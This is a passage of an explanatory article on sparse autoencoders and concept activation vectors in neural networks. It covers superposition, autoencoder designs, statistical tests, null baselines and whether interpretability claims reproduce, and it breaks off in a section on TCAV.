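# Do sparse autoencoders and concept-based explanations support measurable, lasting claims about neural networks?

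## What are sparse autoencoders and concept-based explanations?

Sparse autoencoders and concept-based explanations are methods for describing the inside of a neural network in terms people understand. A neural network is the kind of program used in image classifiers and chatbots. It turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions, using numbers called weights that are learned in training rather than set by a programmer. An engineer can learn almost nothing about why the network labelled a photograph "zebra" by reading the weights one at a time. Researchers therefore search the numbers the network computes between input and output for patterns that match concepts people already have, such as stripes or sarcasm.

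For a concept-based explanation, a person picks a concept and then searches a neural network's intermediate numbers for it. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network, which researchers train on the intermediate numbers of the first. It produces a long list of unnamed patterns, and somebody then has to work out what each one stands for, if anything.

### Activations and directions

Neural networks compute in layers, each taking its input from the layers before it. For one input, a layer produces a list of numbers called the activation. A language model has one activation per layer for every token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Activations can be long, with 512 or 1,024 numbers even in the deliberately small models studied in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023).

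A list of 512 numbers can be treated as a point in a 512-dimensional space, just as two numbers give a point on a map. A direction in that space assigns a fixed weight to each number, and the weighted sum gives how far the point lies along that direction. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes each activation as lying at different distances along thousands of directions at once, many of which training has tied to properties of the input that help with prediction.

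Such a property is called a feature, though the word has no settled definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, and any property that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. They wrote with the third in mind but said they were not overly attached to it. The lack of a settled definition matters because nobody has a list of a language model's true features against which to check a method for finding them.

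The idea that networks represent features as directions goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis. If features 1, 2 and 3 are present with strengths a₁, a₂ and a₃, and their directions are w₁, w₂ and w₃, then the activation is roughly

a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃

The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for words. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result near the list for "queen". Elhage and colleagues also give a mechanical reason to expect this structure. A neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum, so it can usually detect a feature in a single step only if that feature lies along a direction. The hypothesis concerns only how the network stores a feature. The network may need many nonlinear steps to work out whether a sentence is sarcastic before it stores the answer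 as a position along a line.

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish a weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which some concepts are directions, from a strong version, in which all are. They report that the strong version fails for some models. According to *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026), the name covers a family of hypotheses that differ on when two representations count as the same. Most of the methods below can work if only the weak version holds, as long as the concepts that matter are among those represented as directions.

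### More features than dimensions

A neuron is a single position in the list, and the simplest arrangement would be for each neuron to represent one feature. Parts of some networks come close to this. For example, early layers of the image classifier InceptionV1 contain neurons that respond to curves and little else. Such neurons are rare in language models. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call neurons that respond to several unrelated things polysemantic.

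A neuron can be polysemantic, meaning it responds to more than one feature, just because the features' directions are rotated relative to the neurons. Suppose two features lie in perpendicular directions, each lined up with one neuron. If both directions are turned by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, though the features are still perpendicular and turning the axes back would separate them again. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use this case to warn that a polysemantic neuron does not by itself show that a network has too few dimensions to give each feature its own.

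The more interesting explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than its activation has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Because these directions are not exactly perpendicular, the presence of one feature slightly shifts the readings for others, an effect called interference. Interference stays low if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because features that interfere with each other then seldom appear together.

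Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in networks small enough to inspect completely. They gave a network five features of differing importance and two dimensions to store them in, then varied how often the features appeared. When the features were present most of the time, the network learned to give the two most important ones a dimension each and drop the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs of opposites. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. These results establish that superposition can happen and show when it does in these toy networks. Elhage and colleagues added that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and later researchers have disputed how much superposition explains about large models.

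Shi and colleagues give an even smaller example, in which two features share a single number. The network stores the first feature minus the second, so +1 means the first is present, −1 means the second is, and 0 means neither is. The scheme fails only when both are present, because they cancel. If each feature is present one time in a hundred, independently, a decoder that reads the positive and negative parts separately captures about 99 per cent of the variation in each feature, while a purely linear readout captures half, however rare the features are. A linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect a property, can therefore do badly on a feature that the network has stored well.

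### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features outnumber dimensions, the older statistical tools for breaking up data, such as principal component analysis, cannot list them all, because they return at most as many directions as there are dimensions. A sparse autoencoder has no such ceiling. It takes an activation x and computes a much longer list z, then tries to rebuild x from z:

z = ReLU(E·x + b)

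x̂ = D·z + c

The first line is the encoder and the second is the decoder. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. E and D are tables of weights, and b and c are constant offsets. Training sets all four while the network under study stays frozen. Each entry of z belongs to one latent. Each latent also has a direction, its column in D, written d₁, d₂ and so on. The decoder adds up these directions, each scaled by its latent's entry in z. The set of directions is called the dictionary.

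Training adjusts the weights to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term, the L1 penalty, adds λ to the loss for every unit of latent value, so training favors reconstructing each activation with nearly all latents at zero. Researchers report the resulting sparsity as L0, the average number of latents active at once. As Cunningham and colleagues explain, the hope is that if each activation is a sum of a few directions from a large unknown set, a dictionary that reconstructs activations from a few directions at a time will contain a close match for each unknown direction.

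Two dimensions are enough to show what the penalty contributes. Take three directions of length one, 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0)  d₂ = (−½, √3/2)  d₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

They sum to zero. Now let the activation be x = (2, 0). The code z = (2, 0, 0) rebuilds it exactly, because 2·d₁ = (2, 0). The code z = (3, 1, 1) rebuilds it exactly as well:

3·d₁ + d₂ + d₃ = 2·d₁ + (d₁ + d₂ + d₃) = 2·d₁

The code (2 + t, t, t) also reconstructs the input exactly for any positive t, so training on reconstruction error alone would not favour one code over another. The penalty favours (2, 0, 0), because the latent values add up to 2 + 3t, which is smallest at t = 0. The penalty is 2λ for (2, 0, 0) and 5λ for (3, 1, 1). Counting active latents also favours (2, 0, 0), which has one active latent, while (3, 1, 1) has three.

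The code (2, 0, 0) is correct only if the network used the first feature alone. If the network had combined three parts of the first feature with one part of each of the others, the activation would still have been (2, 0), and the autoencoder would still have favoured (2, 0, 0), which has a tiny reconstruction error but would be the wrong answer. Shi and colleagues give an extreme case with the same three directions. When all three features are present in equal strength, the activation is (0, 0), the same as when none is present, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart. Sparsity is therefore an assumption the researcher makes, often a reasonable one, and a good reconstruction does not confirm it.

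### Ways of enforcing sparsity

The L1 penalty shrinks every active latent a little, including the ones that are right. In the same example, with λ = 0.2, the loss is lowest when the first latent is 1.9 instead of 2, because the small error adds 0.01 to the loss and the lower penalty subtracts 0.02. The penalty can also be reduced without making the latents any sparser. Doubling the length of every direction and halving every latent value leaves the reconstruction unchanged and halves the penalty, so researchers usually hold the directions to length one. Much of the design work since 2023 has aimed to get sparsity without the shrinkage.

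- In the original ReLU version, the L1 penalty pushes weak latents down until ReLU sets them to zero.
- In the TopK version of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the encoder keeps the k largest values for each token and zeroes the rest, so the loss needs no sparsity penalty.
- Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, pool that budget across a batch of tokens, so that a simple token can use one latent and a complicated one more than 80; after training, a single fixed threshold replaces the ranking.
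- In the JumpReLU version of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, each latent has its own learned threshold, below which its value becomes zero and above which it passes unchanged, and the penalty falls on the number of active latents instead of their size.
- The Matryoshka version of Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, usually takes its sparsity from BatchTopK and adds a nesting rule: the first few latents must rebuild the activation alone, then a larger group that includes them must do so, and so on up to the full dictionary.

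JumpReLU can't be trained in the usual way, because training follows slopes and the number of active latents has no slope to follow. It stays flat and then jumps by one. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead estimate the slope of the *average* loss from the cases that fall close to the threshold.

The nesting rule addresses a problem that sparsity creates. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for female names and can learn another that responds only to "Lily". Using both on the word "Lily" takes two active latents where one would do, so training tends to switch the general latent off for that word, leaving it to respond to female names except Lily. The nesting rule trains the early latents to reconstruct the input without the later ones, so the general latent is still needed for "Lily".

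### Two routes to a concept

Sharkey and colleagues describe the two approaches as looking for the components that fill a given role and looking for the roles of given components. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the version of the concept-first approach that gave this literature much of its vocabulary. To find "striped" in an image classifier, an analyst collects photographs of striped things (about 30 from a search engine were enough in some experiments) and a set of random photographs. The analyst runs both sets through the network, records the activations at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The classifier's boundary is a flat surface in activation space, and the direction at right angles to it is the concept activation vector. Kim and colleagues then used the vector to test whether nudging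 activations towards "striped" raises the network's score for "zebra". A simpler method skips the classifier and subtracts the overall average activation from the average over examples that have the property.

The concept-first approach gives analysts control over which concept they study. They know what the direction is meant to represent because the examples define it, and anyone can dispute the examples. But the approach can only find concepts that someone thought to look for and could illustrate with data. A direction that separates striped photographs from random ones may also reflect other features the striped photographs share.

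A sparse autoencoder reverses this order, and its latents are given meanings only after training. Training needs a large supply of activations but no labels or list of concepts, and the resulting dictionary may include things nobody would have thought to search for. A person then reads passages on which a latent is active and proposes a description, or a language model does, since dictionaries soon grew too large to label by hand. In the work of Cunningham and colleagues, GPT-4 supplied labels such as "legal terms and court case references". Each label is a guess about one latent, based on a sample of the text on which it is active. Many authors now call a unit of the autoencoder a "latent" rather than a "feature" because they are still trying to find out whether it matches a feature of the model.

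### A short history

The ideas behind sparse autoencoders and concept-based explanations predate the current literature. Sparse dictionary learning, which represents data as sums of a few elements from a large set, dates from the 1990s, and arithmetic on word embeddings dates from 2013. Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors for image classifiers in 2017. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) cites sparse, interpretable sentence embeddings from 2018 as an early precedent in NLP.

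Researchers first tried to explain language models one neuron at a time. Shu and colleagues describe how OpenAI used GPT-4 to write explanations for the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2, and how polysemantic neurons limited this approach. Work on toy models in 2022 proposed superposition as the explanation for such neurons, which gave researchers a reason to try dictionaries. In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues and a separate team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, trained sparse autoencoders on small transformers (the type of network behind modern language models). Both teams found latents that looked far more like single concepts than neurons did.

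Sparse autoencoders grew quickly. In 2024 Anthropic trained a dictionary of 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the leading models, although only about 12 million of them were ever active. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained one of 16 million on GPT-4 and held the share of dead latents to 7 per cent. The labels had also become more abstract, such as "sycophantic praise" for a latent from Claude and "humans have flaws" for one from GPT-4. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models, which outside researchers could test. Its makers cautioned that 30 million latents would not establish that there are 30 million features, since many probably overlap.

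Doubts about these methods grew from 2025. That January, Sharkey and 28 colleagues, some of whom had helped build the methods under review, called sparse dictionary learning the most popular approach of its kind and listed many of its practical and conceptual limits. They left open whether superposition is true of networks or merely a useful way to think about them. Other researchers began comparing sparse autoencoders with autoencoders that had random parts, with a second training run, and with plain probes, which early papers had mostly not done. By October 2026, Lamsiyah and colleagues had 138 studies of language models to survey. They distinguished four questions that authors had often conflated, even though a method can succeed on one and fail on the others. The questions are whether an autoencoder recovers the structure it is meant to find, whether a latent's description makes predictions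 that could distinguish it from rival descriptions, whether an explanation identifies computations the model really uses, and whether any of this helps with a practical task.

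## What would make a claim about a model's internals measurable and lasting?

Suppose a researcher trains a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 latents on a language model, reads the passages on which latent 812 is most active, and reports that "latent 812 represents sarcasm". This example is invented, but many real labels take the same form. The sentence could answer any of the four questions that Lamsiyah and colleagues separate. As claims, these are recovery (the model really has such a feature), description ("sarcasm" is the right name for what activates the latent), use (the model relies on the latent to handle sarcastic text) and usefulness (the latent is good for something, such as filtering reviews).

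### Four claims and the evidence for each

In their survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence for each claim rather than whole papers, because one paper can have strong evidence for a description but weak evidence that the description is useful. Their scheme has two rows for usefulness because prediction and control need different tests.

| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
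|---|---|---|---|
| Description | A label that fits selected passages | The label predicts activity on unseen passages, with and without the property | The label also holds up on near-misses and counterexamples, and separates the latent from similar ones |
| Use by the model | Latents that are active together, or a change in behaviour without adequate controls | A targeted edit has the predicted effect on behaviour | Tests with altered meanings, controls for reconstruction error, and checks on other pathways |
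| Usefulness for prediction | A correlation in the training data | Accuracy on held-out data against a relevant baseline | Accuracy on new kinds of data, with equal supervision for rival methods and checks for confounding or leaked data |
| Usefulness for control | A few selected successes | Improvement over a baseline, with effects on other abilities measured | Rival methods with matched selection and control, plus tests of robustness, side effects and persistence |

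The scheme has no row for recovery. Researchers can measure recovery directly only when they know the true directions, which they don't for a real language model. They can, however, generate artificial activations from a known dictionary and count how many of its directions an autoencoder finds. In one such experiment in the survey, a TopK autoencoder found 98.4 per cent of the 128 directions when it kept 20 latents per input and 23.4 per cent when it kept 50.

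A latent can fit a description without the model using it in the way the description suggests. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) trained autoencoders on two small Pythia language models and paired each latent with the next token that was most over-represented when the latent was active. It then removed the contribution of each of the latents with the strongest pairings and checked whether the model got worse at predicting the paired token in particular. Of 405 latents, 45 per cent passed, against 0.5 per cent of control latents with matched activity. The pairing was therefore informative, but more than half of the best-paired latents had no specific effect that the experiment could detect. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a steeper drop in a search for translation features in Gemma 2 and 3, where only one of the 22 latents that met a strict discovery criterion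 had robust causal effects.

An edit can produce the expected output without acting on the mechanism the model normally uses. Lamsiyah and colleagues give an example with an activation of three numbers, in which the output is the second number plus the third. Input A produces (2, 0, 1) and input B produces (0, 0, 0), so the outputs are 1 and 0. The first number differs between the inputs, but the model ignores it. The second could affect the output, but it is zero for both inputs. Copying A's position along the direction (1, 1, 0) into B changes B's activation to (1, 1, 0) and its output to 1, as if the edit had transferred the mechanism. But the third number, which carries the difference in the unedited model, is still 0. The edit changed the output through the second number, a pathway the model was not using, which is why the stronger grade for use includes checks on other pathways.

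### Explanations as statistical estimates

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for treating explanations of neural networks as statistical estimates. An explanation would then come with a margin of error and a comparison to systems in which there is nothing to find.

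The demonstration uses BERT, an early language model, with every weight set at random. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some components of its activations correlated with whether the review was positive at p < 0.05, and a probe predicted the sentiment better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests would probably remove the correlations. A follow-up with 1,000 sentences is harder to dismiss, because it compared probes on the ordinary, trained BERT with probes on 100 random copies:

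p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

Sentiment probes on the trained BERT model beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but the test found no significant difference between them and probes on the random copies at any layer. A random network still gives different words different numbers, so a probe can learn which words go with good reviews. Guessing was therefore the wrong baseline. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, and its lead over the random copies was larger in later layers. Probes for parts of speech beat the random copies, though only in the middle layers. Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem, since they can also produce interpretable-looking latents on random networks.

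*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four ways for an explanation to fail:

- Estimation error: the answer changes with the sample, the seed or the settings, or the analyst has not corrected for the number of tests.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, as would happen if the model stored sarcasm along a curve and the analyst allowed only straight directions.
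- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- Mismatch between measure and claim: the analyst measures one thing and reports another, for example by treating a probe's success at reading sarcasm as evidence that the model computes it.

More data reduces estimation error but does not by itself fix the other problems. Mismatch between evidence and claim is especially common with latents, because researchers often choose them by how their activity varies with some behaviour and then use them for steering or ablation. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that how a latent's activity varies with a behaviour does not in general determine what happens when the latent is steered or ablated. Ordinary prompts reveal a model's output only for the activations they produce, so two models could agree on all of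 those and still react in opposite ways when their activations are pushed in a new direction.

One example, picked after the main analysis, used Gemma-2-9B and the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent that ranked first on a discovery score barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the one that ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Across four pairs of model and autoencoder, predictions from the model's gradients (the slopes of its output) got the direction of an ablation's effect right in 91 to 97 per cent of cases where there was an effect. Predictions from a probe were right in only 17 to 35 per cent, worse than a coin toss, possibly because the probe read only the final token and so predicted no change for latents active only on earlier tokens.

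### Stating what an explanation must answer

On the statistical view, an explanation is a surrogate model: a simpler stand-in that answers a stated set of questions about the network. The analyst chooses the questions and how much weight each gets, the kinds of explanation to allow, and a measure of error. The error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

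where D measures how far apart two answers are. For latent 812, the questions might be "is the latent active on this passage?", the permitted explanations might be short English descriptions, and D might be 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. If the lowest achievable L is still high, the explanations are misspecified. If exactly one explanation reaches the lowest L, the task is identifiable, apart from differences the analyst has agreed to ignore.

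A tiny network shows how identifiability can fail. It copies an input of 0 or 1 to two internal nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. Suppose an explanation is a list of the nodes that matter, and the test is to set all other nodes to 0 and see whether the output stays the same. "A alone", "B alone", and "A and B" all pass. Choosing the shortest explanation still leaves a tie between "A alone" and "B alone", because the two nodes are interchangeable.

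Testing more interventions can shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly, and can never enlarge it. If we set A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1. Under the explanation "B alone", the output would be 0, so that explanation is wrong. The same intervention on B rules out "A alone", leaving "A and B". In a large network, though, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates. Until they are separated, an honest report includes every explanation that still fits.

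Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. The codes (2, 0, 0) and (3, 1, 1) in the earlier example both rebuilt the activation exactly, so the sparsity penalty was the only basis for choosing between them. Some theorems guarantee recovery of the right dictionary, but they rely on idealised assumptions that real activations may not meet.

### One label, four tests

The claim about latent 812 can now become four statements, each of which could turn out to be false.

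| Claim | Testable statement | Measure | Null baseline | Refuted if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | An autoencoder trained this way finds a feature as rare and as faint as sarcasm when one is there. | Add a known direction to the activations on random tokens, retrain, and find the closest latent. | The closest latent after retraining without the added direction. | The two are about equally close. |
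| Description | Latent 812 is more active on sarcastic text than on sincere text with similar wording. | How often, in fresh pairs of passages, the sarcastic one gets the higher value. | The best latent from a randomised copy of the model, selected in the same way. | Latent 812 scores no higher. |
| Use | The model depends on latent 812 to understand sarcasm. | Subtract the latent's contribution and count how often the model still knows whether a sarcastic reviewer liked the film. | Subtract other latents of similar activity and size. | Accuracy falls no further than with those latents, or falls as much on sincere reviews. |
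| Usefulness | Latent 812 makes a better sarcasm filter than a simpler method does. | The share of new reviews that the filter sorts correctly. | The same filter built with shuffled labels, and a probe built with the correct ones. | Either does as well. |

The recovery test evaluates the training recipe, since nobody can look up whether the model has a sarcasm feature. The test of use can also miss parts of the computation. In the two-node network, removing A changes nothing because B takes over, even though A is part of the computation. If ablating latent 812 changes nothing, that is evidence that the model doesn't depend on the latent, which is a narrower claim than that the latent plays no part.

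Null baselines can change the meaning of a score. *SAE-Audit* (2026) used activations from text about clinical trials to check whether the names given to latents held up. On the standard test, the names held up for 46 per cent of latents, compared with 25 per cent of neurons and 20 per cent of random directions. On a harder test, the figures were 25, 7 and 4 per cent. Although latents scored lower on the harder test, it gave much better evidence for them, because their score was about six times that of random directions, up from about twice on the standard test.

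### Testing 65,536 latents at once

How the researcher picked latent 812 also matters. Suppose no latent has anything to do with sarcasm, and the researcher tests all 65,536 at p < 0.05. About 0.05 × 65,536 ≈ 3,277 will pass by chance, and the strongest of these may appear closely related to sarcasm.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here it gives 0.05 / 65,536, or about 7.6 in ten million, which keeps the chance of even one false positive at or below 5 per cent. Weak but real associations will fail this stricter threshold. The random-copy test above cannot meet it with 100 copies, because its smallest possible p-value is then 1/101, or about 0.0099. Meeting it would take more than 1.3 million copies.

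Two other methods avoid this problem with less computation. The researcher can choose a latent using one half of the text and test only that latent on the other half, at the ordinary threshold, or compare the *best* latent in the trained model with the best latent in each of 20 random copies. With either method, a latent could still pass the test by reliably detecting something else, such as exclamation marks.

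Another option is to tolerate some false positives and limit their expected share, the false discovery rate. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) did this for the 512 most active latents from one layer of Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews. The method gives each latent a knockoff, a synthetic variable that has the same correlations with the other latents but adds no information about sentiment. A classifier then uses both to predict sentiment. Latents count as discoveries if they are more useful to the classifier than their knockoffs by a wide enough margin. The number of knockoffs that are more useful than their latents by the same margin gives an estimate of how many discoveries are false. With the target set at 10 per cent, 129 latents passed, so about 13 of them could be false.

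That guarantee is loose because Enkhbayar drew the doubles from a bell-curve distribution, while real latents cannot go below zero and are often exactly zero. Enkhbayar also concludes that the other 75 per cent carry no relevant signal, which does not follow, since a test can miss real associations. The discoveries are associations with a label, so they don't show whether the model uses those latents.

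Researchers can fool themselves with a single latent too, by checking the results as they come in and stopping when they look good. Anytime-valid tests remain valid even when researchers do this. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) adapts them to experiments that edit a model's internals. The analyst bets against a proposed value for the average effect, starting with a stake of 1. If the proposed value is right, the chance that the stake *ever* reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. An analyst who sees it reach 20 can therefore reject the value and stop, however often they have looked.

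In GPT-2 Small, Asiaee needed 102 runs to establish that a circuit of 13 attention heads (components that move information between tokens) restored at least 90 per cent of a behaviour on average. A more conservative bound required 1,875 runs. Asiaee tested circuits and a digit classifier rather than autoencoder latents, but the method requires only a score between 0 and 1, which ablating a latent could provide. For concept-based explanations, *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) had already introduced betting tests of whether a concept matters to a classifier's predictions, with a way to control the false discovery rate.

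These statistical methods cannot establish whether the score is the right one, as Asiaee acknowledges. One simplified version of the digit classifier agreed with the original 99 per cent of the time when the test swapped each internal unit with probability 0.1, and 69 per cent when the probability was 0.5. Both figures are good estimates, but they measure different quantities. A formal guarantee can also apply to something broader than a feature. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) derive an upper bound on a language model's prediction loss using its autoencoder's reconstructions. They count the bound as informative if it is lower than the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens, which is a low bar, and they explicitly do not address what individual latents mean.

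### What counts as lasting

A claim can pass its test once and fail the next time. In neuroscience, research groups given the same dataset and the same question reached different results. For a claim about a model's internals, "lasting" can mean that it survives five changes:

- a new seed, with the autoencoder retrained on the same activations;
- a new dictionary size, such as 16,384 latents or 262,144;
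- new text, from sources that played no part in choosing or labelling the latent;
- a changed model, for instance after further training;
- another team's analysis, with its own examples, code and judgement calls.

The number 812 will not stay the same through even the first of these, because training orders the latents arbitrarily. The researcher has to say beforehand what would count as the same latent in another dictionary: a similar direction, activity on the same tokens, or the same effect when ablated. A larger dictionary might also split sarcasm among several latents, so the researcher should say whether a group of latents would count.

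For questions about seeds, each training run counts as one data point, because more tokens from the same autoencoder don't show how results vary between runs. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used 13 runs for each design it compared. The permutation test pools the 26 scores, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of 13, and counts how often the gap between groups is at least as large as the observed one. Three runs per design would be too few. There are only 20 ways to split six scores into two groups of three, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.1, however large the difference.

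A claim can last and still be false. If the network combined three features as (3, 1, 1), an autoencoder that prefers sparse codes could return (2, 0, 0) with every seed. A claim can also fail after further training because the training changed how the model handles sarcasm, even though the claim was right about the original model. Failure with a new seed is stronger evidence against a claim, because the model is the same and only the autoencoder has changed.

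### Does an explanation only need to be useful?

An engineer might find most of this irrelevant, because if latent 812 filters sarcastic reviews well, it hardly matters whether the model "really has" a sarcasm feature. An advantage of this pragmatic view is that it makes non-identifiability much less troubling, since two incompatible explanations that work equally well are both fine. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shares much of this pragmatism.

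Usefulness also has to be measured, and a benchmark without a null baseline or a margin of error can produce spurious results. Suppose a filter for insincere reviews sorts 80 per cent of reviews correctly. That is poor if a probe with the same labels gets 85 per cent, and worthless if 80 per cent of the reviews are sincere and the filter labels every review sincere. Pragmatists can drop the claims about recovery and use, but if they plan to keep using the filter, they still need evidence that it will work on next year's reviews, and perhaps on the next version of the model.

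The statistical proposal exempts exploration. A researcher browsing latents for ideas doesn't need a null baseline to note that latent 812 might be related to sarcasm. The requirements apply once the researcher reports the connection as a finding.

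## How well do concept-based explanations hold up?

Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors with a significance test and called the whole procedure testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). Much of the later work on concept-based explanations builds on TCAV. Researchers have since found several ways a concept can pass the test even though its vector represents something else.

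### The test, step by step

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether stripes matter to an image classifier when it recognises zebras.

1. The analyst trains a linear classifier to tell striped photographs from random ones at one layer, and scales the resulting concept activation vector to length one. Call it v.
2. For each zebra photograph, the analyst computes the gradient of the zebra score, which lists how fast the score rises as each number in the activation rises.
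3. Multiplying the gradient by v, number by number, and adding up gives the directional derivative. It measures how fast the zebra score would rise if the activation moved towards "striped".
4. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs with a positive derivative.
5. The analyst repeats all this with new random photographs, typically 500 times, and tests whether the average score differs from 0.5.

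In a layer with only two numbers, striped photographs might average (6, 5) and random ones (2, 2). To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses the difference between the averages instead of a classifier. The difference, (4, 3), has length 5, so v = (0.8, 0.6). For a zebra photograph with the gradient (2, 1), the derivative along v is 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.2. If a second set of random photographs averages (3, 1), v becomes (0.6, 0.8).

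| Zebra photograph | Gradient | Derivative, first random set | Derivative, second random set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | (1, −1) | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 3 | (−1, −1) | −1.4 | −1.4 |
| 4 | (1, 2) | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 5 | (1, 0) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| TCAV score | | 4/5 = 0.8 | 3/5 = 0.6 |

If ten such runs average 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the t statistic is (0.7 − 0.5) / (0.1/√10) ≈ 6.3, well above the usual threshold of about 2.3. With 500 runs and the same spread, an average of 0.52 would also pass (t ≈ 4.5), so a score can be statistically significant even when it barely differs from 0.5.

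Kim and colleagues assumed that a meaningless vector scores 0.5. In *Explaining Explainability* (2024), Nicolson, Schut and colleagues instead measure this baseline by training vectors on sets of random images and averaging their scores. With either baseline, every run reuses the same striped photographs, so the test accounts only for chance variation in the random sets.

TCAV did well in an experiment where Kim and colleagues could work out the right answer. They trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with one-word captions printed at the bottom, and varied how often the captions were wrong. A network that relies on the picture should still do well without the captions. By that standard, all four networks relied mainly on the picture for cabs, while their reliance on it for cucumbers depended on how often the captions had been wrong. The TCAV scores closely followed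 both patterns. But pictures and captions are easy to tell apart, and most of the later problems have come from concepts that are harder to distinguish.

### Variation between random sets

Photograph 2's derivative in the example is close to zero, so a small turn of the vector changed its sign. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved that the variances of the vector and of each derivative fall in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. The variance of the TCAV score often doesn't fall, because the score counts only signs, and the estimated derivative for an input whose true derivative is zero keeps changing sign however precise the vector becomes. In their experiments on images, tables, text and models that combine images with text, the variance of the vectors fell roughly as predicted throughout, while the variance of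 the score stayed about constant in most settings. An analyst could get 0.7 from one run and report an influence, then get 0.5 from the next and report none.

For a stable direction, which matters for steering, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend a single run with as many random examples as possible, using the difference of averages instead of a trained classifier. *FastCAV* (2025) uses nearly the same method, but subtracts the average of *all* the photographs from the striped average, which gives an identical direction after scaling. For a stable score, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend splitting the random examples among many small runs, because averaging s independent runs divides the variance by s.

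Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, dispute the splitting. Each small run produces a noisier vector, which pulls the expected score towards 0.5. They would train one vector on everything and let each photograph cast a graded vote:

vote = Φ(derivative / standard error of the derivative)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. If the standard error is 0.4 for every photograph in the example, photograph 2 counts as 0.69 with the first random set and 0.31 with the second, instead of 1 and 0. The two TCAV scores become 0.73 and 0.65 instead of 0.8 and 0.6. If the derivatives follow a bell curve, using a flatter curve in place of Φ gives a score with the same average as the many-run score and about a third less variance.

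The two recommendations are compatible because splitting helps when votes are yes or no and is unnecessary when they are graded. Some cases remain unsettled even with graded votes. If a concept has no effect on an input, a graded vote is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, however many examples the analyst collects, so its variance is 1/12, compared with 1/4 for a yes-or-no vote.

### What the vector stands for

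The choice of concept photographs can matter far more than the choice of random ones. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained vectors for 32 concepts in one scene classifier, once with photographs from the ADE20k collection and once with photographs from Pascal. Both sets of vectors detected their concepts well: on average, a photograph with the concept outranked one without it 92 per cent of the time for ADE20k and 88 per cent for Pascal. Yet the two vectors for the same concept were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

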